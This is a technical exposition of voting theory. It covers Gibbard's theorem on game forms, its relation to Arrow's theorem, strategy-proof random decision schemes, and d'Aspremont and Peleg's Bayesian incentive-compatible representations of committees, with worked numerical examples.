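Replacing rankings with grades or points does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard proved his voting result through a more general theorem about game forms. A game form is any procedure without chance in which each participant chooses a strategy and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy may be a ranking, a set of grades or a plan for several rounds of voting.

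A game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so Gibbard asks whether each participant always has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the rest do. He calls a game form "straightforward" if everyone has such a strategy for every possible preference. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, states Gibbard's result that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one participant can force any outcome by choosing the right strategy.

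Suppose three members grade each alternative from 0 to 10, the highest total wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative. One member prefers a to b and b to c. The table shows two possible totals from the other members' grades.

| Total from the other two members | a | b | c | What the third member needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 5 | 14 | 0 | Give b at most 1, so that a can win |
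| Second case | 0 | 5 | 14 | Give b at least 9, so that b beats c |

No single set of grades is best for the third member in both cases. Even if the member has a clear opinion of how good b is, the best grade to give b depends on the other ballots.

The general theorem follows from the result for rankings. Suppose each member has a dominant strategy for every ranking they might hold. The committee could then ask members for their rankings and have a clerk play the corresponding strategies for them. A member who reported a false ranking would make the clerk play a different strategy, which could not give that member a better result, so this new rule is strategy-proof.

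The new rule can still produce every outcome that the original procedure can. If some combination of strategies leads to x, each member in turn can switch to a dominant strategy for a ranking with x at the top, and the outcome will remain x. With three or more possible outcomes, the new rule therefore has a dictator, who is also a dictator in the original procedure. If the dictator played the dominant strategy for a ranking with x at the top and the others could still produce a different outcome y, they could also produce y with their dominant strategies for rankings with y at the top. The new rule would then pick y although its dictator had ranked x first, which is a contradiction.

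### The connection with Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's own proof uses Arrow's theorem. As Vlek explains, it turns a strategy-proof rule into a group ranking. The ranking places x above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each member's order of the two unchanged. If at least three alternatives can win under the rule, these comparisons form a consistent ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the absence of a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must then have a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original rule.

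If a deterministic rule represents the three-person majority committee, any two members who prefer x to y both rank x first once x and y have moved to the top, so x wins. These comparisons therefore match pairwise majority votes. At the cyclic profile they form a cycle instead of a ranking, which again shows that the rule cannot be strategy-proof.

Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite found a more direct connection in 1977. Their theorem, as stated in *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023), is that with three or more alternatives, a rule is unanimous and strongly monotonic if and only if it is a dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows because a strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win has both properties.

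Reny proves the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem and Arrow's theorem side by side, in almost the same words. Everyone starts by ranking a first and b last. One member after another then moves b up their ballot, a place at a time, until it reaches the top. The winner is a at the start and b at the end. By strong monotonicity, the winner can change only when b passes a on some member's ballot. Applying the same property again shows that a wins whenever the member whose ballot changed the winner ranks a first, whatever the others report. The argument works for any alternative, so each one has a member who can impose it. These must all be the same person, because otherwise two members could impose different alternatives at the same time.

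To prove Arrow's theorem, Reny tracks the top of the group ranking instead of the winner, and uses independence of irrelevant alternatives in place of strong monotonicity. The argument about winners needs strong monotonicity. Plurality voting lacks this property, and with three members the winner changes when the second member moves b above a, even though that member is not a dictator.

The economist William Vickrey anticipated the connection in 1960. According to Vlek, he argued that independence and a form of monotonicity prevent manipulation, and conjectured the converse. Nipkow's *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (2026) formalises two proofs of Arrow's theorem and derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them. Sen's direct proof has the advantage of needing only the small set described above, whereas proofs that use Arrow's theorem need voters to be free to report every ranking.

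### Does manipulation do any harm?

The theorem implies that at some preference profile a voter can gain by lying, but not that lying is common or bad. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" purely as a technical term for strategically misreporting preferences, which sometimes arguably leads to a better result.

Suppose five members vote by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Two rank the alternatives a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, b, a. If everyone votes honestly, a and b tie with two votes each and a wins, although b is the Condorcet winner. The fifth member can make b win by voting for it instead of c, and a majority of the committee prefers b to a.

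The lie in the opening Borda example has the opposite effect. There, b is the Condorcet winner under honest voting, and the third member's false ballot replaces it with a. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, warns that when voters misreport, the winner may not represent the electorate's wishes at all. This can happen even when every lie looks sensible on its own. Suppose three members use the Borda rule, again with ties broken alphabetically:

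| Member | True ranking | False ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a, d | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d | c, d, a, b |

With honest ballots, a, b and c have 6 points each and a wins the tie. If only member 2 lies, b wins, and if only member 3 lies, c wins. Member 1 can protect a against either of these lies by submitting the false ballot in the first row. But if all three lie, d wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, even though every member truly ranks it last.

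Strategic voting can give two members with identical preferences different amounts of influence, even under an anonymous rule, which gives everyone the same formal opportunity to manipulate. One member may calculate better or hear how the others intend to vote. Even among the fully informed members in Kube and Puppe's experiment, many did not use a profitable lie. The committee probably never meant to reward skill at calculation or knowledge of others' votes. A strategy-proof rule would remove both advantages, since members would need to know only their own rankings to vote well. With three or more alternatives, however, a deterministic rule can be strategy-proof only by giving all the influence to one person.

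Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why members might not manipulate a rule even when they could. Integrity gives uneven protection, because honest members are worse off when others lie. Widespread ignorance is more promising, because honest voting may then be the better choice on average, even under a rule without a dictator.

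## Voting rules that use chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that use chance, such as drawing a ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice. Voters cannot gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. No voter is certain to decide the outcome. This rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and adopts that voter's first choice. The probabilities may differ between voters but cannot depend on the ballots.

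### Honesty when the outcome is a lottery

A ranking does not settle which of two lotteries a member prefers. Someone who ranks the alternatives a, b, c might prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c, or the reverse. Gibbard therefore assumes that voters maximise expected utility. A utility function u fits a ranking if it gives a higher number to each alternative than to those ranked below it. Let d(x, P) be the probability that decision scheme d gives alternative x at profile P. The scheme is strategy-proof if, for every voter i, every true ranking Pᵢ, every utility function u that fits it, every false ranking Pᵢ′ and all reports P₋ᵢ by the others,

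Σₓ u(x) d(x, (Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) ≥ Σₓ u(x) d(x, (Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ)).

There is an equivalent test that does not mention utility. For a member with the ranking a, b, c, expected utility equals

u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × Pr(a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] × Pr(a).

The differences in brackets can be any positive numbers, so an honest ballot is best for every utility function that fits the member's ranking if and only if no lie can raise either the chance that a wins or the chance that a or b wins. With more alternatives, the condition is that no lie can raise the chance that one of the member's top k alternatives wins, for any k.

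The equal lottery at the cyclic profile fails this test. Member 1's false ballot b, a, c lowers the chance of a from 1/3 to 0 but raises the chance of a or b from 2/3 to 1.

### Gibbard's theorem

Drawing a ballot is not the only strategy-proof scheme. Gibbard also describes drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them. In a footnote he quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's idea of giving each voter several tickets for a first choice, fewer for a second and fewer still for a third, and then drawing one ticket. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 tickets, each alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda points. For the honest ballots of the opening Borda example, the three schemes give these probabilities:

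| Scheme | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw a ticket | 39% | 44% | 17% | 0% |
| Draw two alternatives and vote | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

The lie that worked under the Borda rule now hurts the member who tells it. If the third member reports a, c, d, b instead of a, b, c, d, that member still gives a three tickets. But the two tickets for b go to c and d, one each, and the member likes both less than b.

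Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. By his 1977 theorem, every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. The committee could get the same lotteries by drawing one of these schemes, with probabilities that don't depend on the ballots, and applying it. The ticket scheme, for example, amounts to drawing a voter and then one of that voter's tickets.

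The proof starts with a member who swaps two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot, x and the alternative y just below it. If the swap raised the total probability of the alternatives above x, a member with the original ranking who cared about little except whether one of them won would gain by making the swap. If it lowered that total, a similar member with the new ranking would gain by undoing it. The same reasoning applies to the top k places for every k except the one that separates x from y. Every other alternative therefore keeps its probability, so the swap can only move probability between x and y. It cannot move any from y to x, because the swap raises y on the ballot.

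These conditions are also sufficient. A member can turn an honest ballot into any false one by swapping neighbouring alternatives, each time raising one above another that the member truly prefers. Each swap either moves probability from the preferred alternative to the other or leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the false ballot cannot benefit the member.

Suppose another member swaps a different pair, w and z. At least one of x and y is outside this pair, so that swap does not change its probability. The amount of probability that moves between x and y when the first member swaps them therefore depends on the other ballots only through how they order x and y. Gibbard shows that this amount is the sum of a part that depends only on the first member's own ranking and a part that depends only on how each member orders x and y. He builds the unilateral schemes from the parts that depend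 on a single ballot, and votes between two alternatives from the rest.

Some mixtures of this kind are not strategy-proof. For example, a unilateral scheme that always picks one voter's second choice gives that voter a reason to lie. Gibbard's full theorem therefore also requires each scheme in the mixture to meet the two conditions on swaps, which makes each scheme strategy-proof by itself.

The theorem assumes strict rankings. If voters may express indifference, the sequential dictatorship mentioned earlier is strategy-proof but is not a mixture of this kind. Gibbard treats this exception as minor, because any strategy-proof scheme must still match such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent.

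### Why only random dictatorship remains

In the example, drawing a ticket can elect c although all three members prefer both a and b to it. Drawing two alternatives has the same defect, and can reject an alternative that every member ranks first, because the draw may leave it out. Gibbard proves that with three or more alternatives, a scheme that is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient must be a random dictatorship.

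It is enough to assume that each alternative wins for certain at some profile, which is a weaker condition than efficiency. d'Aspremont and Peleg take this version of the result from an unpublished 1980 paper by Hylland, and it also follows from Gibbard's full theorem. If x is certain to win at some profile, every scheme in the mixture must pick x there. Duple schemes are confined to two alternatives and can never pick a third, so the mixture contains none. Each remaining scheme depends on one voter, who has some ballot that makes x certain. That voter must also get x by honestly ranking it first, since otherwise they would gain by lying. This holds for every alternative, so the voter is a dictator within that scheme, and the mixture is a random dictatorship.

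Hylland's own theorem goes further by allowing voters to report utilities instead of rankings. According to Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, he showed that even then a strategy-proof scheme that respects a unanimous first choice must be a random dictatorship. The committee therefore cannot use information about how strongly members feel without giving someone a reason to exaggerate.

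The simpler proof that Dutta and colleagues offered has a gap. In an erratum to the published version, also titled *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) acknowledge that one step interchanges two limits without justification and that they can repair the step only with extra assumptions. The gap does not affect the result for rankings, which rests on Gibbard's theorem.

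These theorems depend on allowing voters to have almost equal utilities for two alternatives. Dutta and colleagues give an example in which other schemes become possible if a voter's utilities for any two alternatives must be either equal or at least a fixed amount apart. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) likewise proposes ruling out manipulation only for voters whose utility functions belong to a chosen set.

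### Which committees have a strategy-proof representation

d'Aspremont and Peleg use Hylland's result to determine which distributions of power are compatible with strategy-proofness. Take a proper committee in which all the members together can win. Their theorem states that with three or more alternatives, the committee has a strategy-proof representation if and only if it has exactly one minimal winning coalition.

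Suppose first that S is the only minimal winning coalition. Let every member of S have a positive probability of being drawn, and everyone else none. If a coalition contains all of S and its members rank x first, every ballot that can be drawn has x at the top, so x is certain to win. If a coalition lacks some member of S, that member may rank another alternative first, and x is no longer certain. The winning coalitions are therefore exactly those that contain S, as the representation requires.

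Conversely, suppose a committee has a strategy-proof representation. The full set of members is a winning coalition, so each alternative is certain to be chosen when everyone ranks it first. Hylland's result then implies that the representation is a random dictatorship. Let S now be the set of members with a positive probability of being drawn. By the argument just given, a coalition wins exactly when it contains S, so S is the only minimal winning coalition.

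The unanimity committee passes this test. Its only minimal winning coalition is {1,2,3}, and any random dictatorship that gives each of the three members some chance of being the dictator represents it. If these chances are equal, the scheme is also anonymous, neutral, monotonic and Pareto efficient.

In the majority committee, which the cyclic profile already ruled out, the three pairs of members are the minimal winning coalitions. If members 1 and 2 both rank a first, a should be certain to win, so member 3 must have no chance of being drawn. By the same argument for the other two pairs, members 1 and 2 must also have no chance, so no member can be drawn.

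The chair's committee also fails, even though it has a veto player. The coalition {1,2} must always win, so member 3 can have no chance of being drawn. Member 2 can have none either, because {1,3} must also always win. The chair is therefore always drawn, and becomes a dictator who no longer needs a colleague's support.

A committee meets this condition only if its veto players can decide without anyone else. The five permanent members of the Security Council cannot, because their combined weight in the representation given earlier is 35 and the quota is 39. They need any four of the other ten members, so the Council has 210 minimal winning coalitions and no strategy-proof representation for three or more alternatives.

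Even the unanimity committee might not want the scheme that represents it, because the scheme has to match the committee only in which outcomes each coalition can guarantee. If members 1 and 2 rank *a* first and member 3 ranks it last, *a* still wins with probability 2/3 in an equal draw. Member 3 can keep *a* from being certain but cannot rule it out, which is much weaker than a usual veto. A draw that gives member 1 a 98% chance and the others 1% each also represents the committee. For committees with a veto player but several minimal winning coalitions, d'Aspremont and Peleg keep the lotteries and require only that honest voting be best for each member given that member's beliefs.

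### Fairness and the lost compromise

An equal random dictatorship gives every member the same chance of choosing the winner. It never picks a Pareto-dominated alternative, because the winner is always somebody's first choice. A minority also keeps some influence. Two like-minded members of a committee of ten decide the outcome a fifth of the time, whereas under majority rule the other eight could always outvote them.

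However, random dictatorship ignores everything below first place on each ballot. Dutta and colleagues give the example of 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and all rank the remaining alternative second. That shared second choice would beat any other alternative by 999 votes to 1, but random dictatorship never picks it.

The loss can be large in a small committee too. Suppose three members have the favourites a, b and c, and all rank d second. Each assigns utility 1 to their favourite, 0.9 to d, and 0.1 and 0 to the other two. An equal draw among the three favourites gives each member an expected utility of (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37, while choosing d would give everyone 0.9. If the committee meets often, luck in the draw will tend to even out, but the average will be no higher.

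If the committee tried to repair the scheme by adopting d whenever the members have three different first choices and the same second choice, and drawing a ballot otherwise, a member could gain by misreporting a ranking. For example, if member 1 assigns utilities of 1 to a, 0.2 to d, 0.1 to b and 0 to c, an honest ballot yields d and a utility of 0.2. Reporting a, b, d, c instead causes a ballot to be drawn, which gives member 1 an expected utility of 0.37. The committee cannot tell this member from one who values d at 0.9, since both have the same ranking.

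Gibbard shows that no adjustment can solve the problem. Suppose any random dictatorship draws member 1 with probability p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. Member 1 ranks x first, everyone else ranks z first, and all rank y second. Member 1's utilities are 1 for x, slightly more than p for y and 0 for z. The others' utilities are 1 for z, slightly more than 1 − p for y and 0 for x. The draw gives member 1 an expected utility of p and each of the others 1 − p, so everyone would prefer y for certain. With three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof scheme can therefore avoid lotteries that everyone would exchange for another only if it is an ordinary dictatorship, where the dictator always gets their first choice and would never agree to an exchange.

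A strategy-proof scheme also cannot always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. They study schemes that instead guarantee the Condorcet winner a minimum probability of winning. One such scheme draws two alternatives at random and holds a vote between them. With m alternatives and an odd number of voters, the Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 2/m. This probability is 1/2 for four alternatives and 1/5 for ten.

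Gibbard considers all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. This is fair when members share a good second choice, but it seems too harsh when they care only about their favourites, because a random draw then loses little and removes any reason to lie.

### Drawing two members instead of one

A committee may use its vote to produce a shortlist and leave the final choice to a later stage. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, preprint, July 2026) studies schemes that assign probabilities to shortlists. Members judge a shortlist by their expected utility from the final choice. The schemes must be strategy-proof, and if every member ranks the same alternative first, they must select only that alternative.

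If members expect each alternative on a shortlist to have an equal chance in the final stage, a new kind of scheme becomes possible. A random bi-dictatorial rule draws a pair of members by fixed probabilities and shortlists their first choices. The pair may also consist of the same member twice, in which case that member's favourite is chosen alone. In the paper's example, the draw has these probabilities:

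| Members drawn | 1 alone | 2 alone | 3 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

If members 1 and 2 rank a first and member 3 ranks b first, the rule selects a alone with probability 0.5, b alone with probability 0.1, and a shortlist of both with probability 0.4. If the committee then tosses a fair coin to choose from the shortlist, a wins with probability 0.7 overall. An ordinary random dictatorship that draws the three members with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would give the same final chances whatever the members' rankings.

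The equal chances are essential. Suppose members 1 and 2 are drawn, and member 2's favourite is b. Member 1 assigns utility 1 to a, 0.9 to c and 0 to b, and believes that a would beat b in the final stage with probability 1/4, while c would beat b with probability 2/3. Member 1 then gets an expected utility of 0.6 from naming c, compared with 0.25 from naming a, the true favourite. Karmokar and colleagues prove that only random dictatorships remain when members may hold unequal beliefs of this kind.

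With equal chances, random bi-dictatorial rules are the only rules that work for committees of up to three members, and for larger committees choosing among four or more alternatives. When a committee of four or more members chooses among exactly three alternatives, some other schemes also work. Their probabilities depend on which group of members ranks each alternative first, and not all of them are mixtures of deterministic strategy-proof rules. Even these schemes shortlist at most two alternatives, each of them some member's first choice, so a compromise that everyone ranks second is never shortlisted.

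## Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility

A strategy-proof rule must make honesty the best choice against every combination of ballots, even those a member thinks will never occur. Committee members usually know something, but not everything, about one another's preferences. d'Aspremont and Peleg therefore require only that an honest ballot give each member the best result on average, given that member's beliefs about the others. The chair's committee, which has no strategy-proof representation for three or more alternatives, can meet this weaker condition if the chair's beliefs satisfy one restriction.

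### Types, beliefs and honest voting

The model comes from John Harsanyi's 1967–68 work on games with incomplete information. Each member i has a type tᵢ, which is everything relevant that only this member knows. d'Aspremont and Peleg split the type into the member's true ranking Rᵢ and a second part, τᵢ, for everything else. Two chairs with the same ranking can differ in type if only one has heard the colleagues discuss the vote.

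A member i of type tᵢ believes that the other members have types t₋ᵢ with probability pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ). These beliefs may depend on the member's own ranking. For example, someone on a hiring committee who disliked a candidate's interview might expect colleagues to have disliked it too.

Suppose we know each member's utilities. A decision scheme d is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if honesty gives every member the highest expected utility when all the others are honest. For every member i, every type tᵢ and every false ranking Qᵢ, this means

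Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) Σₓ uᵢ(x; tᵢ) d(x, (Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ)) ≥ Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) Σₓ uᵢ(x; tᵢ) d(x, (Qᵢ, R₋ᵢ)),

where the outer sums run over the possible types of the other members and R₋ᵢ stands for their true rankings.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, introduced this condition for collective decisions in which an agency can also pay or charge the participants. One of their results explains why the beliefs matter. Suppose we dropped the beliefs and required honesty to be best whenever the others are honest, whatever their types. Any reports that the others could make would be honest for some combination of types, so honesty would have to be best against all possible reports. Assuming that the others are honest therefore does not weaken the requirement by itself. The condition becomes weaker only because members average over what they think the others' types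 are.

Under the earlier rule for the chair's committee, the chair's first choice wins unless both colleagues prefer the chair's second choice, which then wins. Suppose the chair's true ranking is a, c, b. The chair believes there is a 0.4 probability that both colleagues prefer c to a, and a 0.2 probability that both prefer b to a. The table compares the honest ballot with a false one that swaps b and c.

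| Chair's ballot | Chance of a | Chance of c | Chance of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a, b, c (false) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Let the chair's utility be 1 for a, 0 for b and v for c. The honest ballot gives an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4v, and the false one gives 0.8. The chair does better by lying if v is less than 0.5, which means that the chair's utility for c is closer to that for b than to that for a.

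The committee sees only the ranking, so it cannot tell these two chairs apart. d'Aspremont and Peleg therefore define a scheme as ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) if it is BIC for all utility functions that fit the members' rankings. The rule above is not OBIC for this chair's beliefs, because honesty is best only for some values of v.

### A test without utilities

An equivalent test needs only the rankings and the beliefs. The scheme is OBIC if and only if, for every member and every k, an honest ballot minimizes the probability that one of the member's k lowest-ranked alternatives wins when everyone else is honest.

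The chair in the example has two such groups to check. The first contains only b, the chair's lowest-ranked alternative. Its chance of winning is zero under the honest ballot and 0.2 under the false one, so the honest ballot passes this test. The second group contains b and c. The chance that one of them wins is 0.4 under the honest ballot but only 0.2 under the false one, so the rule is not ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible.

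Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015), in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, state the same test from the other end of the ranking. Honesty must maximise, for every k, the chance that one of the member's top k alternatives wins. The previous section applied this test to strategy-proof decision schemes, and it works here for the same reason. There, honesty had to maximise this chance at every profile, whereas here it has to do so only on average over the profiles that the member considers possible. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (2020) accordingly describes OBIC as Gibbard's 1977 condition with a different notion of equilibrium.

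With three alternatives, each type has five false rankings and two groups to check, which makes ten inequalities, all linear in the scheme's probabilities. So if two schemes are OBIC for the same beliefs, choosing between them at random with fixed probabilities is also OBIC for those beliefs. d'Aspremont and Peleg use this fact to make their rule more symmetrical.

### From one belief to every belief

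A scheme can be OBIC for one set of beliefs but not another. If the chair above had given both events a probability of 0.2, swapping b and c would not have lowered the chance of losing a. d'Aspremont and Peleg prove that a scheme is OBIC for every set of beliefs if and only if it is strategy-proof.

A strategy-proof scheme makes honesty best at every profile, so honesty is also best on average, whatever weights a member gives to the profiles. Conversely, suppose a member could gain by lying at some profile. If that member is certain that the others have the rankings in that profile, the average covers only that profile, so lying is better on average and the scheme is not OBIC for this belief.

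d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had reached a similar result by a different route. They kept the members' beliefs fixed and required honesty to be best however the others behaved, including when the others made the same announcements regardless of their types. A member facing such colleagues knows exactly which reports to expect, and beliefs about their types no longer matter. Honesty must then be best against every combination of reports, just as if the beliefs could vary.

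Relaxing strategy-proofness in this way means assuming that the designer knows enough about the members' beliefs and that each member expects the others to vote honestly. The second assumption is easy to satisfy in the chair's committee, while the first is harder to satisfy.

### A rule for committees with a veto player

d'Aspremont and Peleg say that a member has free beliefs if those beliefs do not depend on the member's own type. Their main theorem states that if some veto player has free beliefs, the committee has an OBIC representation that is Pareto efficient and monotonic, for any number of alternatives. The other members may have any beliefs at all.

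The representation also picks the Condorcet alternative whenever there is one. A Condorcet alternative dominates every other alternative, which means that for each rival, all the members of some winning coalition prefer it to that rival. In the majority committee, this is the same as a Condorcet winner. In the chair's committee, it must be the chair's favourite, and for each rival, at least one colleague must also prefer it. If the chair ranks the alternatives a, b, c and both colleagues rank them b, a, c, then b is the Condorcet winner but there is no Condorcet alternative, because the chair prefers a to b and both colleagues prefer b to a.

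The proof builds a rule that gives a special place to one veto player with free beliefs and to one alternative. With the chair and a in these places, the rule works as follows:

| Chair's ballot | Colleagues' ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| b or c first | Any | The chair's first choice |
| a first, x second | At least one prefers a to x | a |
| a first, x second | Both prefer x to a | x with probability α(x), otherwise a |

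Only α(b) and α(c) are left to choose. As before, the chair assigns probability 0.2 to both colleagues preferring b to a and 0.4 to both preferring c to a. If α(b) = 1 and α(c) = 0.5, the chair loses a with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 when ranking b second and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 when ranking c second.

Swapping b and c no longer raises a's chance of winning. A chair whose true ranking is a, c, b would only exchange a 0.2 chance of c for a 0.2 chance of b, which is worse. Ranking c first would make c certain to win, whereas the honest ballot gives a some chance and never elects anything worse than c. If the chair's favourite is b or c, an honest ballot is certain to elect it. Honesty is therefore best for every chair, whatever their utilities. If α(b) and α(c) were both 1, the chances would be those in the first table, and a chair who cared mainly about a would gain by swapping b and c.

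With more alternatives, the designer finds the rival that the chair thinks is least likely to have the support needed to replace a, and sets α = 1 for that rival. For any other rival x, α(x) is the smallest probability of having this support divided by the probability for x. If the smallest probability is zero, α is 1 for that rival and 0 for all the rest.

The colleagues have no reason to lie either, whatever they know or believe, since each still votes between only two alternatives. The chair can therefore expect them to be honest.

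The rule represents the committee. If the chair and a colleague have the same first choice, it wins. The chair alone cannot guarantee a, because both colleagues may prefer b to a. The two colleagues cannot guarantee anything, because the chair may rank b or c first. The rule is also Pareto efficient. The winner is either the chair's first choice or the chair's second choice behind a, and in the second case both colleagues prefer the winner to a.

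### Why the chair's beliefs must not depend on the ranking

A chair with the ranking a, b, c has no reason to swap b and c if the chance of losing a to b is no greater than the chance of losing a to c. For a chair with the ranking a, c, b, the condition is reversed. If both chairs have the same beliefs, the two chances must be equal, and the designer can make them equal by choosing the right α for each alternative.

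If the chair's beliefs depend on the chair's ranking, there may be no choice of α that works. Suppose a chair who ranks b second thinks the colleagues probably like b too, and so assigns probability 0.4 to both preferring b to a and 0.2 to both preferring c to a. Suppose a chair who ranks c second reverses these probabilities. For the first chair to be honest, 0.4α(b) must be at most 0.2α(c), so α(c) must be at least twice α(b). For the second to be honest, α(b) must be at least twice α(c). Only α(b) = α(c) = 0 satisfies both conditions, and then the chair always wins. This construction therefore does not work for these beliefs, though another kind of rule might.

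In the opposite pattern, where each chair expects the colleagues to prefer the alternative that the chair ranks last, α(b) = α(c) = 1 makes honesty best for both. Free beliefs are therefore sufficient for the construction but not necessary.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the assumption of free beliefs "very restrictive". In their model, everyone knows how each person's beliefs depend on that person's type. If the beliefs do not depend on the type, everyone therefore knows exactly what those beliefs are. The rule for the chair's committee makes direct use of this knowledge, because α(b) and α(c) come from the chair's probabilities.

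Even a small mistake about these probabilities can stop the rule from being OBIC. Suppose α(b) = 1 and α(c) = 0.5, but the chair actually assigns a probability of 0.25, not 0.2, to both colleagues preferring b to a. If the chair's ranking is a, b, c, then a loses with probability 0.25 when the chair votes honestly and 0.2 when the chair swaps b and c. The chair gains from swapping them if he or she likes b only slightly more than c. With utilities of 1 for a and 0 for c, however, the gain can never exceed 0.05, so a chair with even a mild dislike of lying would probably still vote honestly.

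### How much power the colleagues get

The rule treats a differently from b and c, because the colleagues can affect the result only if the chair ranks a first. To reduce this asymmetry, d'Aspremont and Peleg let the committee choose the special alternative uniformly at random and compute the values of α separately for each alternative. If several veto players have free beliefs, the committee also randomly picks which of them gets the special place. The resulting rule is still an OBIC representation with the properties in the theorem, because every rule in the draw is one.

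This version remains neutral only if the beliefs treat the alternatives alike. Members with the same formal power may have different beliefs, and then there may be no OBIC representation that treats those members alike.

The colleagues have little influence under the random version. With three alternatives, there is a 2/3 chance that the special alternative is not the chair's favourite, in which case the chair's favourite wins. With ten alternatives, this chance is 9/10, so the chair gets their favourite at least 90% of the time even when both colleagues oppose it. A committee that gave its chair a veto, but not the right to decide alone, would probably find this unsatisfactory.

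The definition of a representation allows the imbalance because it concerns only what a coalition can guarantee. The designer could even replace α(b) = 1 and α(c) = 0.5 with 0.01 and 0.005. The chair's risk of losing a would be 0.002 in both cases, and the rule would still represent the committee. As these numbers approach zero, the rule approaches a dictatorship, which does not represent the committee.

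This also makes it hard to find a best representation. Under the notion of efficiency that d'Aspremont and Peleg consider, an OBIC scheme is inefficient if another OBIC scheme gives every type of every member at least as high an expected utility, under every utility function that fits the type's ranking, and a strictly higher one in at least one case. They could not prove that an efficient OBIC representation exists. In most committees, a sequence of representations can approach a scheme that is not itself a representation, as in the example, so the usual argument that an optimum exists does not apply.

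One advantage of the random version over the Borda rule is that it is tight if the veto player in the special place gives every combination of the others' types a positive probability. A coalition then gains no power by coordinating false ballots, even if it sees the other ballots before voting.

### Where the theorem stops

d'Aspremont and Peleg test each condition of the theorem with an example. Several examples use members with comprehensive beliefs. Such a member has a type for every combination of rankings that the others might hold, and each of these types is certain that the others hold that combination. OBIC then requires that the member never gain by lying at any profile, just as strategy-proofness does.

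Suppose a committee has at least two minimal winning coalitions and chooses among at least three alternatives. If all members but one have comprehensive beliefs, and that member is not a veto player, the committee has no OBIC representation, even if their beliefs are restricted.

In the majority committee, let members 2 and 3 have comprehensive beliefs, and fix a ballot for member 1 that ranks a first. The remaining scheme for members 2 and 3 must be strategy-proof. Together they can elect any alternative, so by Hylland's result the scheme is a random dictatorship. As with strategy-proof representations, it cannot draw member 2, because members 1 and 3 must be able to elect a without member 2, and likewise it cannot draw member 3.

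If the restricted member is a colleague in the chair's committee, the same reasoning shows that the scheme can draw only the chair, whatever that colleague reports. The chair is then a dictator, so the scheme does not represent the committee.

d'Aspremont and Peleg's theorem requires a restriction on only one member's beliefs. They expect further existence results from restricting the beliefs of several members, but the theorem does not settle that case.

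### Why the rule needs chance

A deterministic version of the chair's rule would have to set each of α(b) and α(c) to 0 or 1. If the chair thinks one rival is more likely than the other to have both colleagues' support, the risks are equal only when both values are 0. d'Aspremont and Peleg use this observation to construct an example in which the chair has free beliefs and both colleagues have comprehensive ones.

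The chair thinks that the colleagues hold one of six pairs of rankings. In each pair, they agree about only one comparison. The example requires six positive and unequal probabilities, which could be the following:

| Colleagues' rankings | Both prefer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and c, a, b | a to b | 1/21 |
| b, a, c and c, b, a | b to a | 2/21 |
| a, c, b and b, a, c | a to c | 3/21 |
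| b, c, a and c, a, b | c to a | 4/21 |
| a, b, c and b, c, a | b to c | 5/21 |
| a, c, b and c, b, a | c to b | 6/21 |

Suppose a deterministic OBIC representation always picks from the core. Once the chair's ballot is fixed, the rule must be strategy-proof for the colleagues. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one colleague is a dictator or at most two alternatives can win. Neither colleague can be a dictator, because the chair and the other colleague can always elect a shared favourite, so at most two alternatives can win.

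Because the rule picks from the core, only the chair's first or second choice can win, and the second can win only when both colleagues prefer it to the first. For each of the chair's rankings, the rule therefore only has to specify whether the second choice wins in that case.

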